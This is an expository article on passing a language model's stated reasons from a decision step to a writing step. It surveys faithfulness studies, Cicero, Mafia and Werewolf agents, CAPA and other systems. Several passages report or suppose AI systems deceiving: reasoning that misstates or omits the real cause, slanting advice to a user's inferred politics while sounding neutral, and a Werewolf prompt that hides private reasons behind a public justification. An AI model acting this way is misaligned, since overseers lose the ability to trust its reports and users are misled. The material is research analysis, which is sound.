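# Passing a model's stated reasoning from a decision step to a text-generation step

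## Why a decision and the text that follows it can disagree

Developers who build systems with large language models, which generate text from the text they receive, sometimes split a job into two steps. In the *decision step*, a model chooses an action or a position, often writing down some reasons for the choice. In the *generation step*, a model, perhaps the same one started afresh, writes the message or report that should carry out the choice. The *handoff* is whatever passes from the decision step to the generation step. It can be a single word, a sentence of explanation, a plan, a checklist, or everything the model wrote while reasoning. Developers include the reasons so that the text will fit the decision, but sometimes it still doesn't. In other cases the text fits the stated reasons, but those reasons are a false account of how the model decided.

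An assistant in a work group's chat, for example, should stay silent most of the time. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies how such an assistant chooses whether to speak at each moment of a conversation. The paper's sample reason for speaking is that the group has accepted an incorrect deadline. The paper's model only makes the choice, so suppose that a second model call then writes the message.

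If the first call passes on only the label "speak", the second call has the chat and an instruction to say something, but isn't told what to say. The conversations that Mendi and Bent used contain five kinds of opening for an assistant: a fact to correct, a concept to define, data to supply, a source to identify, and a discussion to summarize. "Speak" fits all of them. For example, a chat may contain both a misremembered deadline and an unexplained acronym. If the first call chose "speak" because of the deadline, the second could follow the label by writing a clear explanation of the acronym, yet leave the deadline uncorrected or even treat the wrong date as settled.

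### Unrecorded reasons

Using the same model for both calls does not help. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its Messages API, which other programs use to call Claude, as stateless by default, so the caller has to send the full conversation history with every request. If the model did not write down its reason during the first call, or the system discarded the reasoning that contained it, the second call has no access to that reason.

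*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows the same loss in a game. A model hosting Hangman has to pick a secret word and then answer guesses about its letters. It may well pick a word in its hidden reasoning, but the standard chat interface discards that reasoning between turns, so at the next guess the model no longer has the word and has to make up an answer. The paper documents this failure in ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5).

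They also prove that a more capable model would have the same problem. Suppose *cat* and *car* both fit everything said so far, and the player guesses T. The two words require different replies. A model that receives only the public conversation has the same input in both cases, so it gives each possible reply the same probability and cannot be reliably right in both.

The same argument applies to the group chat. If the decision step runs twice on the same conversation, it may choose to speak once because of the deadline and once because of the acronym. If each run passes on only "speak", the writing call receives the same input both times and is equally likely to mention the deadline. It may still pick out the deadline when it rereads the chat, but it does so independently of the decision step's reason. Stating the reason in the handoff solves this problem. So does keeping all the reasoning,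 which Baldelli and colleagues accept as a solution in principle, though they object that the stored text grows too fast to be practical.

### Three links that can break

Some notation makes the rest easier to state. Let X be the original input (here the chat), D the decision, R the stated reasons and Y the output text. A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts and draws from them, so the generation step amounts to

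Y ~ p(Y | X, D, R)

The model samples the output Y from p(Y | X, D, R), the distribution over texts given the input X, the decision D and the reasons R. When the text-generation step receives only the decision label, the model samples from p(Y | X, D) instead. The model may write R after D, as an explanation, or before D, as a *chain of thought*.

The link from D to R breaks when the stated reasons are a false account of the decision. For example, the assistant might write that it spoke up because the deadline was wrong, when in fact it speaks up whenever a manager has just posted. The link from R to Y breaks when the text doesn't follow from the reasons, as when R is about the deadline but the message explains the acronym. The link from D to Y breaks when the text contradicts the decision, as when the assistant decides to object to Friday but writes that Friday works. Anyone who reads the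 full record can spot the last two breaks, but a false reason is much harder to spot because the record may still look consistent.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A principle against acting cannot account for both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. If a writing step were given GPT-5.2's explanation and asked to defend the original choice, it would probably produce an essay on the ethics of inaction. That essay would match the decision and the stated reasons but be wrong about why the model decided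 as it did.

Mayne and colleagues took only one output per question, so a single pair of answers could be a fluke, but their totals are stronger evidence. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of slightly different questions, and had five other models predict each answer to the changed question, with and without the explanation of the original answer. Seeing the explanations removed between 11 and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model tested, so the stated reasons usually contain information about how a model decides. But between 5 and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, including around 7% for the frontier models.

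### Agreement without reliance

The X in p(Y | X, D, R) creates a separate problem. A generation step that still sees the original input can work out what to write from X alone, without using the handoff. This is the *direct path*. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes it in models that fill in a checklist or rubric before giving a verdict, where the verdict depends on the input as well as on the checklist. A verdict that agrees with the checklist is therefore weak evidence that the model used the checklist, because it may have reached the same verdict directly from the input.

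In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) split the question into measurable properties. Reasoning is *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, meaning that the entropy H(Y | R) is low. It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known, meaning that the mutual information I(X; Y | R) is close to zero. It is *necessary* if changing the reasoning changes the answer. They stress that transcripts alone cannot establish necessity. Someone has to alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

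In the group chat, the reason "the contract says Thursday, and they have agreed on Friday" is enough to write a good correction. But if an earlier message in the chat quotes the contract, the writing call could produce the same correction even if the reason were deleted from its input.

The decision and generation steps can agree often even when nothing is passed between them. Suppose a model asked to take a side picks position A with probability 0.9 and position B with probability 0.1, and each step picks independently. Both steps pick A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both pick B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time.

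Two steps with no handoff can agree even more than 82% of the time. The 0.9 might be an average over many questions, and if the model always picks A on nine questions in ten and always picks B on the tenth, the two steps always agree. With an average of 0.9 and independent picks on each question, 82% is the minimum. This overall match rate can hide failures on rare decisions. In the original example, the decision step picks B one time in ten, and without a handoff the generation step follows it on only 10% of those occasions. A developer who sees an 82% match rate may be satisfied, even though the text fails to follow nine in ten of the unusual decisions, which most need a handoff.

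*Agreement* means that the output matches the handoff, whatever caused the match. *Causal reliance* means that changing only the handoff changes the output in the appropriate way. One test is to replace Thursday with Wednesday in the stated reason, leave the chat unchanged, and see which day appears in the message. Experiments that edit checklists and reasoning traces follow this plan. More reliance is not always better. If the chat plainly shows Thursday but the stated reason gets the day wrong, a writing step that relies on the stated reason will misinform the group.

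### What counts as a faithful reason

The usual term for accuracy in the link from D to R is *faithfulness*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In one of their examples, which resembles the two-step arrangement, a separate component trained on explanations writes a justification for a model's decision. These justifications tend to be plausible but aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons attached to it. They also reject asking people to rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because readers who can't otherwise see how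 the model works can only rate how convincing the explanations are.

They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's process and loses information, so for any method, someone will eventually find an input where the explanation and the process differ. The useful question is how faithful the reasons are for a given model, task and kind of input.

Usage of "faithful" varies. Somov and colleagues call a model faithful when its final decision causally depends on the intermediate checklist, which is causal reliance. Either property can be present without the other, since a writing step can rely completely on a false reason, as in the essay on inaction, or ignore a true one.

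For chain of thought, the finding that stated reasons can mislead dates mainly from 2023. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that models rationalised answers influenced by biasing features of the prompt without acknowledging the bias, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake into it, and checked whether the answer changed. The result depended heavily on the task. The answer with the full chain of thought differed from the answer without it more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions.

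Later studies also found the problem on ordinary prompts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the river question 99% of the time, with reasoning based on the places' hemispheres. It also answered no to the reverse question 63% of the time, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Large, systematic contradictions appeared in about 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, the highest rate, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the lowest. Newer models have since replaced both.

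Rates like these depend considerably on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a planted hint in 74.8% of the answers that the hint had influenced. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for the same model. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Comparing absolute figures across papers is therefore risky, and comparisons within one study are more reliable.

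One such comparison matters for any assistant that reads a group's files. In a test called FACE-Eval, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political ones. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. Among the answers that followed the preference, they measured how often the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer. Every model's reasoning included it less often when the information came through the tool. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The decision also appeared less often when models had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history.

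Leaving something out is a different fault from stating a false cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes chains of thought that state nothing false but omit important parts of the decision, so that nobody could predict the action from them. In a handoff, this kind of omission causes the same problem as passing a bare label, because the missing part never reaches the writing step.

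Most of the evidence on the newest commercial models comes from the companies that make them. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less of it in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that its reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It is hard to tell whether the two companies' models are really moving in opposite directions, because the companies measure faithfulness differently and Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a comprehensive set of tests.

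### Text that matches the decision and misleads the reader

Even a perfect record of the decision would not protect the person reading the output. Suppose a model finds a user's politics in some old emails, decides to slant its answer to match, states this plan in its reasoning, and then writes slanted advice in a neutral tone. D, R and Y agree, R is faithful, and Y may well depend on R. Under Gema and colleagues' measure, this would count as a case where the reasoning properly records the decision. But the user sees only Y and takes the advice for a neutral opinion. Similarly, the group-chat assistant could decide to keep the group on the wrong deadline and state that aim in the handoff, and the writing call would then produce a message telling everyone that Friday is confirmed.

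## Systems that decide first and write afterwards

Programmers separated choosing what to say from choosing the words long before language models could do both at once. Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale described this approach in their textbook *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (2000), which *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) cites as the classical model for its meeting assistant. A program that writes weather reports, for example, might first select the fact that rain is coming to the north, then turn it into a sentence. If the wording stage is a set of grammar rules that receives only the selected fact, it can't write about anything else. A language model in the same position usually receives the whole conversation as well, so the conversation can influence the output directly.

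### Cicero: passing on the planned moves

Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning module that predicts what the other players will do and picks Cicero's moves. The module then passes a language model a set of *intents*, which are the moves Cicero plans to make this turn and the moves it will try to get the message's recipient to make. The language model writes the message from the intents, the board and the chat history. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the message may ask the recipient to support that move.

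To train the language model, the team needed human messages labelled with intents. They trained another model to predict moves from conversations in which the players seemed truthful, then used it to label every message as if the conversation had ended there in agreement. The players' actual moves were unsuitable as labels because some players were lying and others changed their plans after later messages. Training on those moves would have taught the language model that a message need not match its plan. On a small test set, the predicted labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

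Diplomacy experts then judged messages written for 126 game situations. With intents, 92.86% of the messages were consistent with Cicero's plan. With the board and chat but no intents, 83.33% still were, presumably because sensible moves are often easy to guess from the position. The effect of the handoff is clearer in the number of inconsistent messages, which fell from 21 without intents to 9 with them.

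Bakhtin and colleagues also kept one position fixed and changed only the intents, which can reveal whether the messages causally depend on them. England's message to France was a request for support when England planned to take Belgium, and an offer of support when England planned to help France into Belgium. They show three such plans for a single position, which illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

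The language model still sometimes wrote messages that contradicted its intents. The team added a filter that caught 65% of these contradictory messages in a test set and blocked 24% of all messages. Cicero sent about 130 messages in an average game. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of four contradictory messages per game that got past the filter, and a single one can lose a player an ally.

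Cicero's plan can also change, because it recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn. A message can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it but contradict the move a few minutes later.

Later assessments rated Cicero's play more highly than its messages. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and human players and concluded that Cicero wins through strategy and has limited skill at deception and persuasion. The French-language outlet Pieuvre reports that Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but that its messages sometimes failed to reflect its real strategic intentions. It quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its talk doesn't reflect what it does. This is much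 harsher than the experts' 92.86%, but the experts compared single messages with the plan at that moment, so changes of plan may explain part of the difference.

USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* adds that Cicero was less deceptive than the human players. Its messages could still fail to match its moves. A person who promises an ally peace and then takes a province has usually planned to, but Cicero may do the same because the language model departed from the plan or because the plan changed.

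Cicero's intents contain moves but no reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their control over how Cicero explained its actions. If an ally asked why a fleet had moved, the language model had to make up an explanation from the board and the chat. The experts checked whether messages followed the decision, but they had no stated reasons to check the messages against.

### Time to Talk: passing on one word

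*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an agent whose decision step passes almost nothing to its writing step, whereas Cicero's at least passes on what to ask for. The agent plays Mafia, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Anyone can post in the chat at any time, so the agent has to choose when to post as well as what to write.

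The system uses the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two separate calls. The first, the *scheduler*, receives the rules, the agent's role and the chat so far, and may answer only "wait" or "send". Its prompt forbids explanations, and the software cuts off its output after seven tokens (word fragments). If the answer is "send", the second call, the *generator*, receives the rules, the role and the chat, along with an instruction to add one very short and relevant message. It is not given a reason for speaking or a topic.

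The scheduler's prompt also depends on how much the agent has been talking. With n active players, an agent that has written less than 1/n of the messages gets a prompt encouraging it to talk more, and an agent above that share gets one encouraging it to hold back. An agent may therefore decide to post mainly because it is below its share, rather than because of anything in the chat.

One of the paper's sample logs shows how this might go wrong. The agent, playing as Jackie, posts that it is still thinking about another player's name. Eleven seconds later it posts "i dont know yet what my thoughts are still figuring it out". Another player points out that the game has only just started. Jackie was in the mafia, so stalling could have been a tactic, but the message also looks like the output of a text-generation step that was told to speak without being given anything to say.

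Eckhaus and colleagues mainly measured timing and whether the agent blended in. Over 21 games with human players, the agent averaged 4.28 messages per daytime phase, and people averaged 4.54. It won about as often as people did, and only 59.6% of the players' guesses identified it. Its wording was less convincing. The agent's messages were more than twice as long as people's, and a simple classifier distinguished the two almost perfectly. Players rated the timing of its messages 3.19 out of 5 and their relevance 2.99.

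The system never records any reasons for sending these messages, so nobody could test whether the messages followed them. For future work, Eckhaus and colleagues suggest having the agent draft a message first and then decide whether to send it.

### Inner Thoughts: passing on a thought

Earlier that year, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) published a design close to this suggestion in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*. Their agent forms short thoughts while other people talk, and speaks when a thought seems worth saying.

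Liu and colleagues chose this design after asking language models to predict who would speak next in real group chats. When the latest message was not directed at anyone in particular, GPT-4o named the right person 12.1% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would (12.7%). Their explanation is that people decide to speak because of interests and thoughts that don't appear in the transcript.

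A new message, or ten seconds of silence, starts a cycle. The system retrieves relevant memories, and a language model writes several thoughts of fewer than 15 words each, such as "I should mention the picnic we had last weekend". In another call, a model weighs the arguments for and against expressing each thought and rates the thought from 1 to 5. If anyone may speak next and the best thought reaches a threshold, the system turns that thought into a message.

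The rating also rises with the time since the agent last spoke:

score = (Σ p(s) · s) × 1.02^(t − τ)

Here p(s) is the probability that the model assigns to rating s, t is the current time step, and τ is the step at which the agent last spoke. Suppose the picnic thought has an average rating of 3.4. After ten silent steps the multiplier is about 1.22, which raises the score to roughly 4.1. One version of the agent has a threshold of 4.09, so it would now speak. The writer receives the picnic thought, but the score passed the threshold only because of the silence.

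This handoff therefore includes the point to make but not the whole reason for making it now. That hardly matters in casual chat, but it would matter more for an assistant that has to explain why it interrupted, since its explanation could leave out the real cause.

Liu and colleagues had ten people watch 50 pairs of simulated conversations and judge which seemed more natural. They preferred the Inner Thoughts version 82% of the time. The other system used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model to predict the next speaker, then wrote each message from a fixed description of that speaker's personality. The two systems therefore differed both in when they spoke and in what their messages drew on, so the preference can't be attributed to either difference alone. Liu and colleagues leave formal *ablations*, which remove one component at a time, to future work.

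Their software would make a test of causal reliance fairly easy. A user can click on any thought to force the agent to express it, so an experimenter could freeze a conversation, force a different thought each time, and compare the messages. The paper reports no such test.

### An utterance policy for Werewolf

Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, adapted the design for Werewolf, a game similar to Mafia, and entered a competition that limits each agent to four messages per game day. Their agent's thoughts are more like instructions than the musings in the original. Each is an "utterance policy", a plan of up to 25 words for what to ask, claim or do next.

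A language model scores each policy from 1.0 to 5.0 on factors such as relevance, strategic value and the risk of giving away secrets. When the floor is open, the agent speaks if its best policy scores at least 4.0. It needs a score of 4.3 to interrupt when someone else is due to answer. If another player addresses the agent directly, it uses its best policy whatever the score. When no policy reaches the threshold, the agent still voices a quick reaction with some probability, which prevents long silences.

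The prompt for the writing call includes the chosen policy, the message that led to it, the agent's role, a summary of the game and the day's chat. It leaves out the score and the scoring call's reasoning. If that reasoning warned that the policy could expose the agent as a werewolf, the writing call wouldn't receive the warning and would have to identify the danger itself.

In a sample game, one message matches its policy closely and another matches more loosely. The agent plays George, a werewolf. Another player, Mei, correctly named him as a werewolf before the others voted her out. One policy is to use an earlier result to make the player Mio restate the case for believing Mei, and George's message makes that request in nearly the same words. A later policy is to narrow the basis of Mei's accusation down to a single statement and have it confirmed again. George instead takes that basis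 for granted and asks whether an accusation that rested on a single statement isn't weak. Whether his message follows the policy depends on how strictly one reads it, and Tanaka and colleagues didn't score messages for this.

Ten people rated 60 logs of games that the agents played against copies of themselves, 30 from the full system and 30 from a simpler one. The simpler system spoke when addressed, stayed silent when someone else was due to speak, and spoke with probability 0.3 when anyone could speak. The full system had higher average ratings on all six measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the raters chose between the two systems, four preferred the simpler one, three preferred the full one, and three called it a tie.

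This result is much weaker than the 82% for Inner Thoughts. Some of that original advantage may have come from an easier opponent, since Liu and colleagues compared Inner Thoughts with a system that relied on an older fine-tuned model, while the Werewolf study compared the full system with a stripped-down version of itself. Ten raters are too few to settle whether this explains the difference. Slowness may also have hurt the full system, which makes five model calls for each message, compared with two for the simpler version. Raters complained that players failed to answer direct questions, though some also said the full system's arguments were better supported.

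### Deception that follows the plan

Werewolf includes a role called the Possessed, a human character who secretly helps the werewolves, often by posing as the Seer, the player who can learn others' true teams. At the start of the first full day, Tanaka and colleagues' software adds a strategy note about falsely claiming to be the Seer to the agent's memory. The note has a weight of one million, so the agent almost always retrieves it. The agent can then form a policy of making the false claim, and the writing call can announce it to the group.

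Here the policy can state both the lie and its purpose, which is to protect the werewolf, so the system would get full marks on a test of whether its message agrees with its policy. The competition's judging rules similarly allow strategically justified lies under the criteria for consistency and for coherence between a player's actions and words.

The agent's voting prompt separates private and public reasons even more plainly. A single model call produces a private reason, a target and a public message. The prompt tells the model to base the private reason on its true role and anything it secretly knows. The public message must name the same target but may rely only on evidence that everyone has seen. The prompt is therefore designed to pass the decision into the public message without the reason behind it. For example, a werewolf might privately vote against the Seer because the Seer is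 dangerous, then tell the group that the Seer's story has been inconsistent.

This wrongs nobody in a game where everyone expects lies. In a work chat, however, the same prompt could produce a recommendation with a respectable public justification and a different private one. Someone would have to compare the two reasons to notice the difference, because checking that the message names the right target would not reveal it.

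### CAPA: committing to a proposition

Khan and colleagues' meeting assistant, CAPA (Collaborative Agent Predictive Architecture), gives its text-generation step the most specific instructions of any system here. CAPA stands in for someone who can't attend a meeting. Before it starts, it receives a profile of that person and a briefing on points they might want to raise.

1. A *Perceiver* keeps a structured record of the meeting. The record covers the current topic, decisions, open questions, people's positions, points already made, and who has the floor.
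2. Three helper calls rank the briefing points by relevance, check whether anyone has already made them, and estimate who ought to speak next.
3. A *Controller* chooses between silence and speech. If it chooses speech, it commits to one *proposition*, meaning a specific claim or question.
4. A *Generator* words the proposition in the absent person's style.
5. After the meeting has moved on, two judging calls compare the system's forecast and its action with what actually happened, and a *Recalibrator* updates the record.

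In one replayed meeting, a group designing a remote control asks whether there are LEDs beneath the buttons. The absent interface designer's briefing includes a point about placing LEDs around or within the buttons to improve visibility and the user's experience. A rival assistant that works directly from the transcript does not respond, because nobody has addressed the designer. CAPA's Controller decides to answer with the point about placement. The Generator then suggests putting the LEDs around or inside the buttons and gives the same two benefits, so both the point and its justification reach the text. The real designer's next words were "Yeah, around the buttons, or in the buttons even".

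The Generator's prompt forbids it to make new decisions or introduce new topics, but also ranks natural-sounding dialogue above conveying exactly the chosen content. The Generator still receives some context directly, rather than only through the Controller's decision, though less than in the other systems. In a timing test with GPT-4o, it received about 3,700 tokens per call, compared with about 15,000 for each call by the Controller and its helpers. Its prompt still tells it to respond to what someone has just said.

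Khan and colleagues replayed 137 recorded meetings, mostly using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They built each test episode around a point that the person treated as absent had made in the recording, and checked whether the assistant made it within five turns. The assistant's message counted only if it made the same point without inventing facts or repeating what others had already said.

| Outcome | Transcript-only assistant | CAPA |
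|---|---:|---:|
| Silent throughout the episode | 51.4% | 2.5% |
| Made the person's point (credited recovery) | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke but earned no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Hallucination rate | 1.5% | 0.6% |

CAPA achieved credited recovery in 52.2% of episodes, twice the transcript-only assistant's 26.1%, but it also made twice as many attempts that earned nothing. CAPA spoke in 97.5% of episodes and the transcript-only assistant in 48.6%, so each earned credit about 54% of the time it spoke. CAPA's gain in recovery therefore came from speaking far more often, at roughly the same accuracy. Equal accuracy could still hide some improvement, because CAPA also attempted the episodes that the transcript-only assistant skipped, which may have been harder. However, these totals don't show that committing to a proposition made the messages more accurate.

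The ablations don't show it either. On 20 of the meetings, Khan and colleagues removed the structured record and the Recalibrator but kept the separate Controller and Generator. Credited recovery fell from 50.5% to 28.1%, close to the transcript-only assistant's 26.1% on the full set. Khan and colleagues credit the record for CAPA's gains, and their evidence supports this for recovery. The evidence is weaker for silence. Without the record, the system was silent in 10.9% of episodes, still far below 51.4%, so other parts of the design probably account for much of its low silence rate. Removing only the Recalibrator lowered recovery slightly, from 53.7% to 49.8% on 20 meetings.

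No version merged the Controller and the Generator into one call while keeping everything else the same, which would be the natural way to find out what the commitment adds. Khan and colleagues argue that choosing a proposition before wording it prevents hallucinations. CAPA's 0.6% hallucination rate is weak support for this, because another rival, which kept notes on its past actions and had no separate commitment step, had a rate of 0.3%.

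The scoring also compares CAPA's message with what the absent person said, not with the proposition the Controller chose. The Generator would therefore earn no credit for faithfully wording a wrong proposition, but could earn credit if it departed from that proposition and happened to make the right point. Khan and colleagues attribute incomplete matches, where a message had the right idea but lacked a qualification, to the Generator. But the qualification might already have been missing from the Controller's proposition, and telling the two faults apart would require comparing the proposition with the message.

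CAPA records the proposition, so its logs should allow the comparison. To test causal reliance, researchers would also swap the chosen proposition for another from the briefing. None of the studies of these conversational systems reports such a test on written reasons or varies how much reasoning the writer receives, although researchers have done both in other kinds of task.

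## Comparisons of passing no reasons, short reasons and full reasoning

An experimenter can find out what stated reasons add by keeping the task and the writing model the same and changing only what the model receives. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such an experiment, though for a shopping app rather than a conversation. The system reads what a shopper has recently searched for, saved and bought, and writes the search query the shopper is likely to type next. Someone who has just bought a phone might look for a case, a charger or a screen protector, so the model must choose a need before it writes the query.

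### Shopping queries with and without reasons

A stronger "teacher" model first writes a rationale in five stages. It describes the task, picks out the relevant behaviour, lists the shopper's possible intentions, compares them and chooses one. The same generator then writes a query under each of three conditions, using the shopper's behaviour alone, the behaviour plus the evidence stage of the rationale, or the behaviour plus all five stages. The team masked the shopper's actual query wherever it appeared in the rationale, so the generator couldn't copy it.

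The scores compare the generated query with the real one. BLEU-1 counts matching words, ROUGE-L counts matching words that appear in the same order, and Jaccard measures the overlap between the two sets of words. A perfect match scores 1 on each.

| What the generator received | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Jaccard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour only | 0.209 | 0.228 | 0.174 |
| Behaviour and short rationale | 0.293 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
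| Behaviour and full rationale | 0.291 | 0.310 | 0.244 |

The short rationale raised ROUGE-L by 38%, and adding the other four stages did not raise it further. The short version scored slightly higher than the full one, but the difference is small enough to treat as a tie. The masking may also have put the full rationale at a slight disadvantage, because the team masked the teacher's final choice only when it was exactly right. Wrong choices stayed in the text and could mislead the generator.

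The team also deleted one stage at a time from the full rationale. Deleting the evidence did the most damage, lowering ROUGE-L from 0.308 to 0.281. Deleting the list of possible intentions or the comparison between them made little difference, and sometimes improved the scores slightly. Even without the evidence, the score was well above the 0.228 for no rationale, so the other stages preserved about two thirds of the gain, although the team concludes that the evidence accounts for most of the benefit. The fraction is approximate because the two experiments used slightly different sets of records. The most likely explanation is that the stages overlap. For example, a comparison between a case and a charger probably mentions the phone that the shopper bought, even if the evidence stage is missing.

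Reasons helped most when the behaviour was ambiguous. The full rationale raised ROUGE-L by only 0.023 when the behaviour pointed directly to the next query. The gain was 0.085 when the model had to work out what would follow from a purchase, and 0.087 when the behaviour suggested several intentions at once. The 0.087 gain nearly doubled a very low starting score of 0.105.

Like CAPA's scores, these scores compare the output with what the person did, not with the handoff, so a query that perfectly followed a mistaken rationale would score badly. The experiment does show that the reasons contained information the generator could use but didn't extract from the behaviour, even though all the behaviour was in its prompt.

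### When deleting the reasons misleads

A later experiment in the same report shows that deleting a handoff can be a misleading test of whether its content matters. A single model wrote its own rationale and then the query, and the team trained it with a penalty on the rationale's length. At one point in training, the rationale had shrunk to one token. Deleting that token lowered query quality by 11.08 percentage points, but replacing it with a shuffled token changed quality by only 0.23 points. The token mainly marked where the query should begin, rather than holding a compressed reason.

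Adding a reason to the text-generation step's input can change the output simply because some text is present, regardless of its content. Comparing "reason" with "no reason" can't separate this effect from the effect of the reason's content, so the comparison needs a third condition in which the step receives a different reason or irrelevant text of the same length.

The penalty eventually eliminated the rationale, and quality fell to 64.8%. The team got better results by rewarding brevity only among outputs that had already passed a quality check. After further refinements to the reward, the model's rationales had a median length of 14 tokens, and it scored 78.6% on quality. A model trained for quality alone wrote rationales with a median length of 62 tokens and scored 73.2%. Very short reasons can evidently be enough for this task if training doesn't reward shortness regardless of quality.

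### MadAgents: removing reasoning from a shared conversation

More reasoning can also do harm. *MadAgents* (Plehn, Schiller and Schmal, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that run MadGraph, a program for simulating particle collisions. An Orchestrator decides which agent to call next and writes that agent's instructions. The Orchestrator shares a conversation with a Planner, which breaks a job into steps, and a Reviewer, which checks the results. All three reason privately before responding.

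The developers chose not to put the Orchestrator's earlier reasoning back into its input each time. They did this because, with the old reasoning included, the Orchestrator repeatedly called the same agent with almost identical instructions instead of moving on to the next step.

They give no counts, so it's unclear how often this happened or whether other models would do the same. They also don't explain why it happened. Perhaps the old reasoning ended in a decision to call a particular agent, and the Orchestrator treated that decision as still pending. The old reasoning may also have been an unfamiliar kind of input, since the demonstrations used GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's models of that generation don't normally see their reasoning from earlier turns.

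Instead of the full reasoning, the system keeps a brief explanation of why the Orchestrator chose this agent and a short "future note" about the next few steps. The developers added the note because the Orchestrator often plans ahead in its private reasoning. Without the note, the Orchestrator would have to work out the same plan again after every call, which takes time and money and might lead to worse decisions.

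The agents that carry out the instructions, called workers, don't see this shared conversation. A worker learns the Orchestrator's reason only if the instruction includes it. For example, the Orchestrator might ask the plotting agent for a histogram with 50 bins without giving the reason for that number.

The system passes short explanations between agents with different jobs, but each worker keeps all its reasoning within its own conversation. Plehn and colleagues say that keeping the full reasoning helps when the Orchestrator asks for a small change to something the worker has made, or when a user asks why the worker did it that way.

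### How long earlier reasoning remains useful

An agent may write down its reasons once and then act on them for several steps. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how long such reasons last. They took successful runs in which Qwen3.5-9B had reasoned before every action, on two sets of tasks, simulated science experiments and online shopping.

They chose a cutoff turn, kept the reasoning up to that point and deleted all the reasoning after it. The original actions and their results stayed in place. At each later turn, they had the model generate four new actions and calculated the share that matched the original:

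recovery rate = (number of matching actions) / 4

Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some supported actions several turns later. For instance, a plan to heat a substance and then measure its temperature could cover both steps unless an unexpected result made it obsolete.

Generating four actions for every turn and cutoff is expensive, so they also tested a cheaper measure. The model assigns a probability to each token of the original action, and they averaged the logarithms of these probabilities with and without the later reasoning:

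d = ℓ(action | all reasoning) − ℓ(action | earlier reasoning only)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If d is 0, deleting the later reasoning made the original action no less likely. If d is about 0.69, the typical token has become half as likely. Recovery rates were generally lower when d was larger.

Their training method uses d to find reasoning that an agent can do without. Starting from the second turn, it deletes one piece of reasoning at a time, and makes the deletion permanent only if neither the current action nor any later one becomes much less likely. The agent then trains on the shortened runs and, in a second stage, gets similar feedback on its own successful attempts. Cheng and colleagues compared the result with ordinary training on full reasoning:

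| Task set | Success, full reasoning | Success, selective reasoning | Reduction in reasoning tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 74.6% | 73.3% | 32.3% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 52.0% | 53.4% | 80.2% |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 65.3% | 65.1% | 46.4% |
| DeepSearch (answering questions by searching) | 35.8% | 35.0% | 62.0% |

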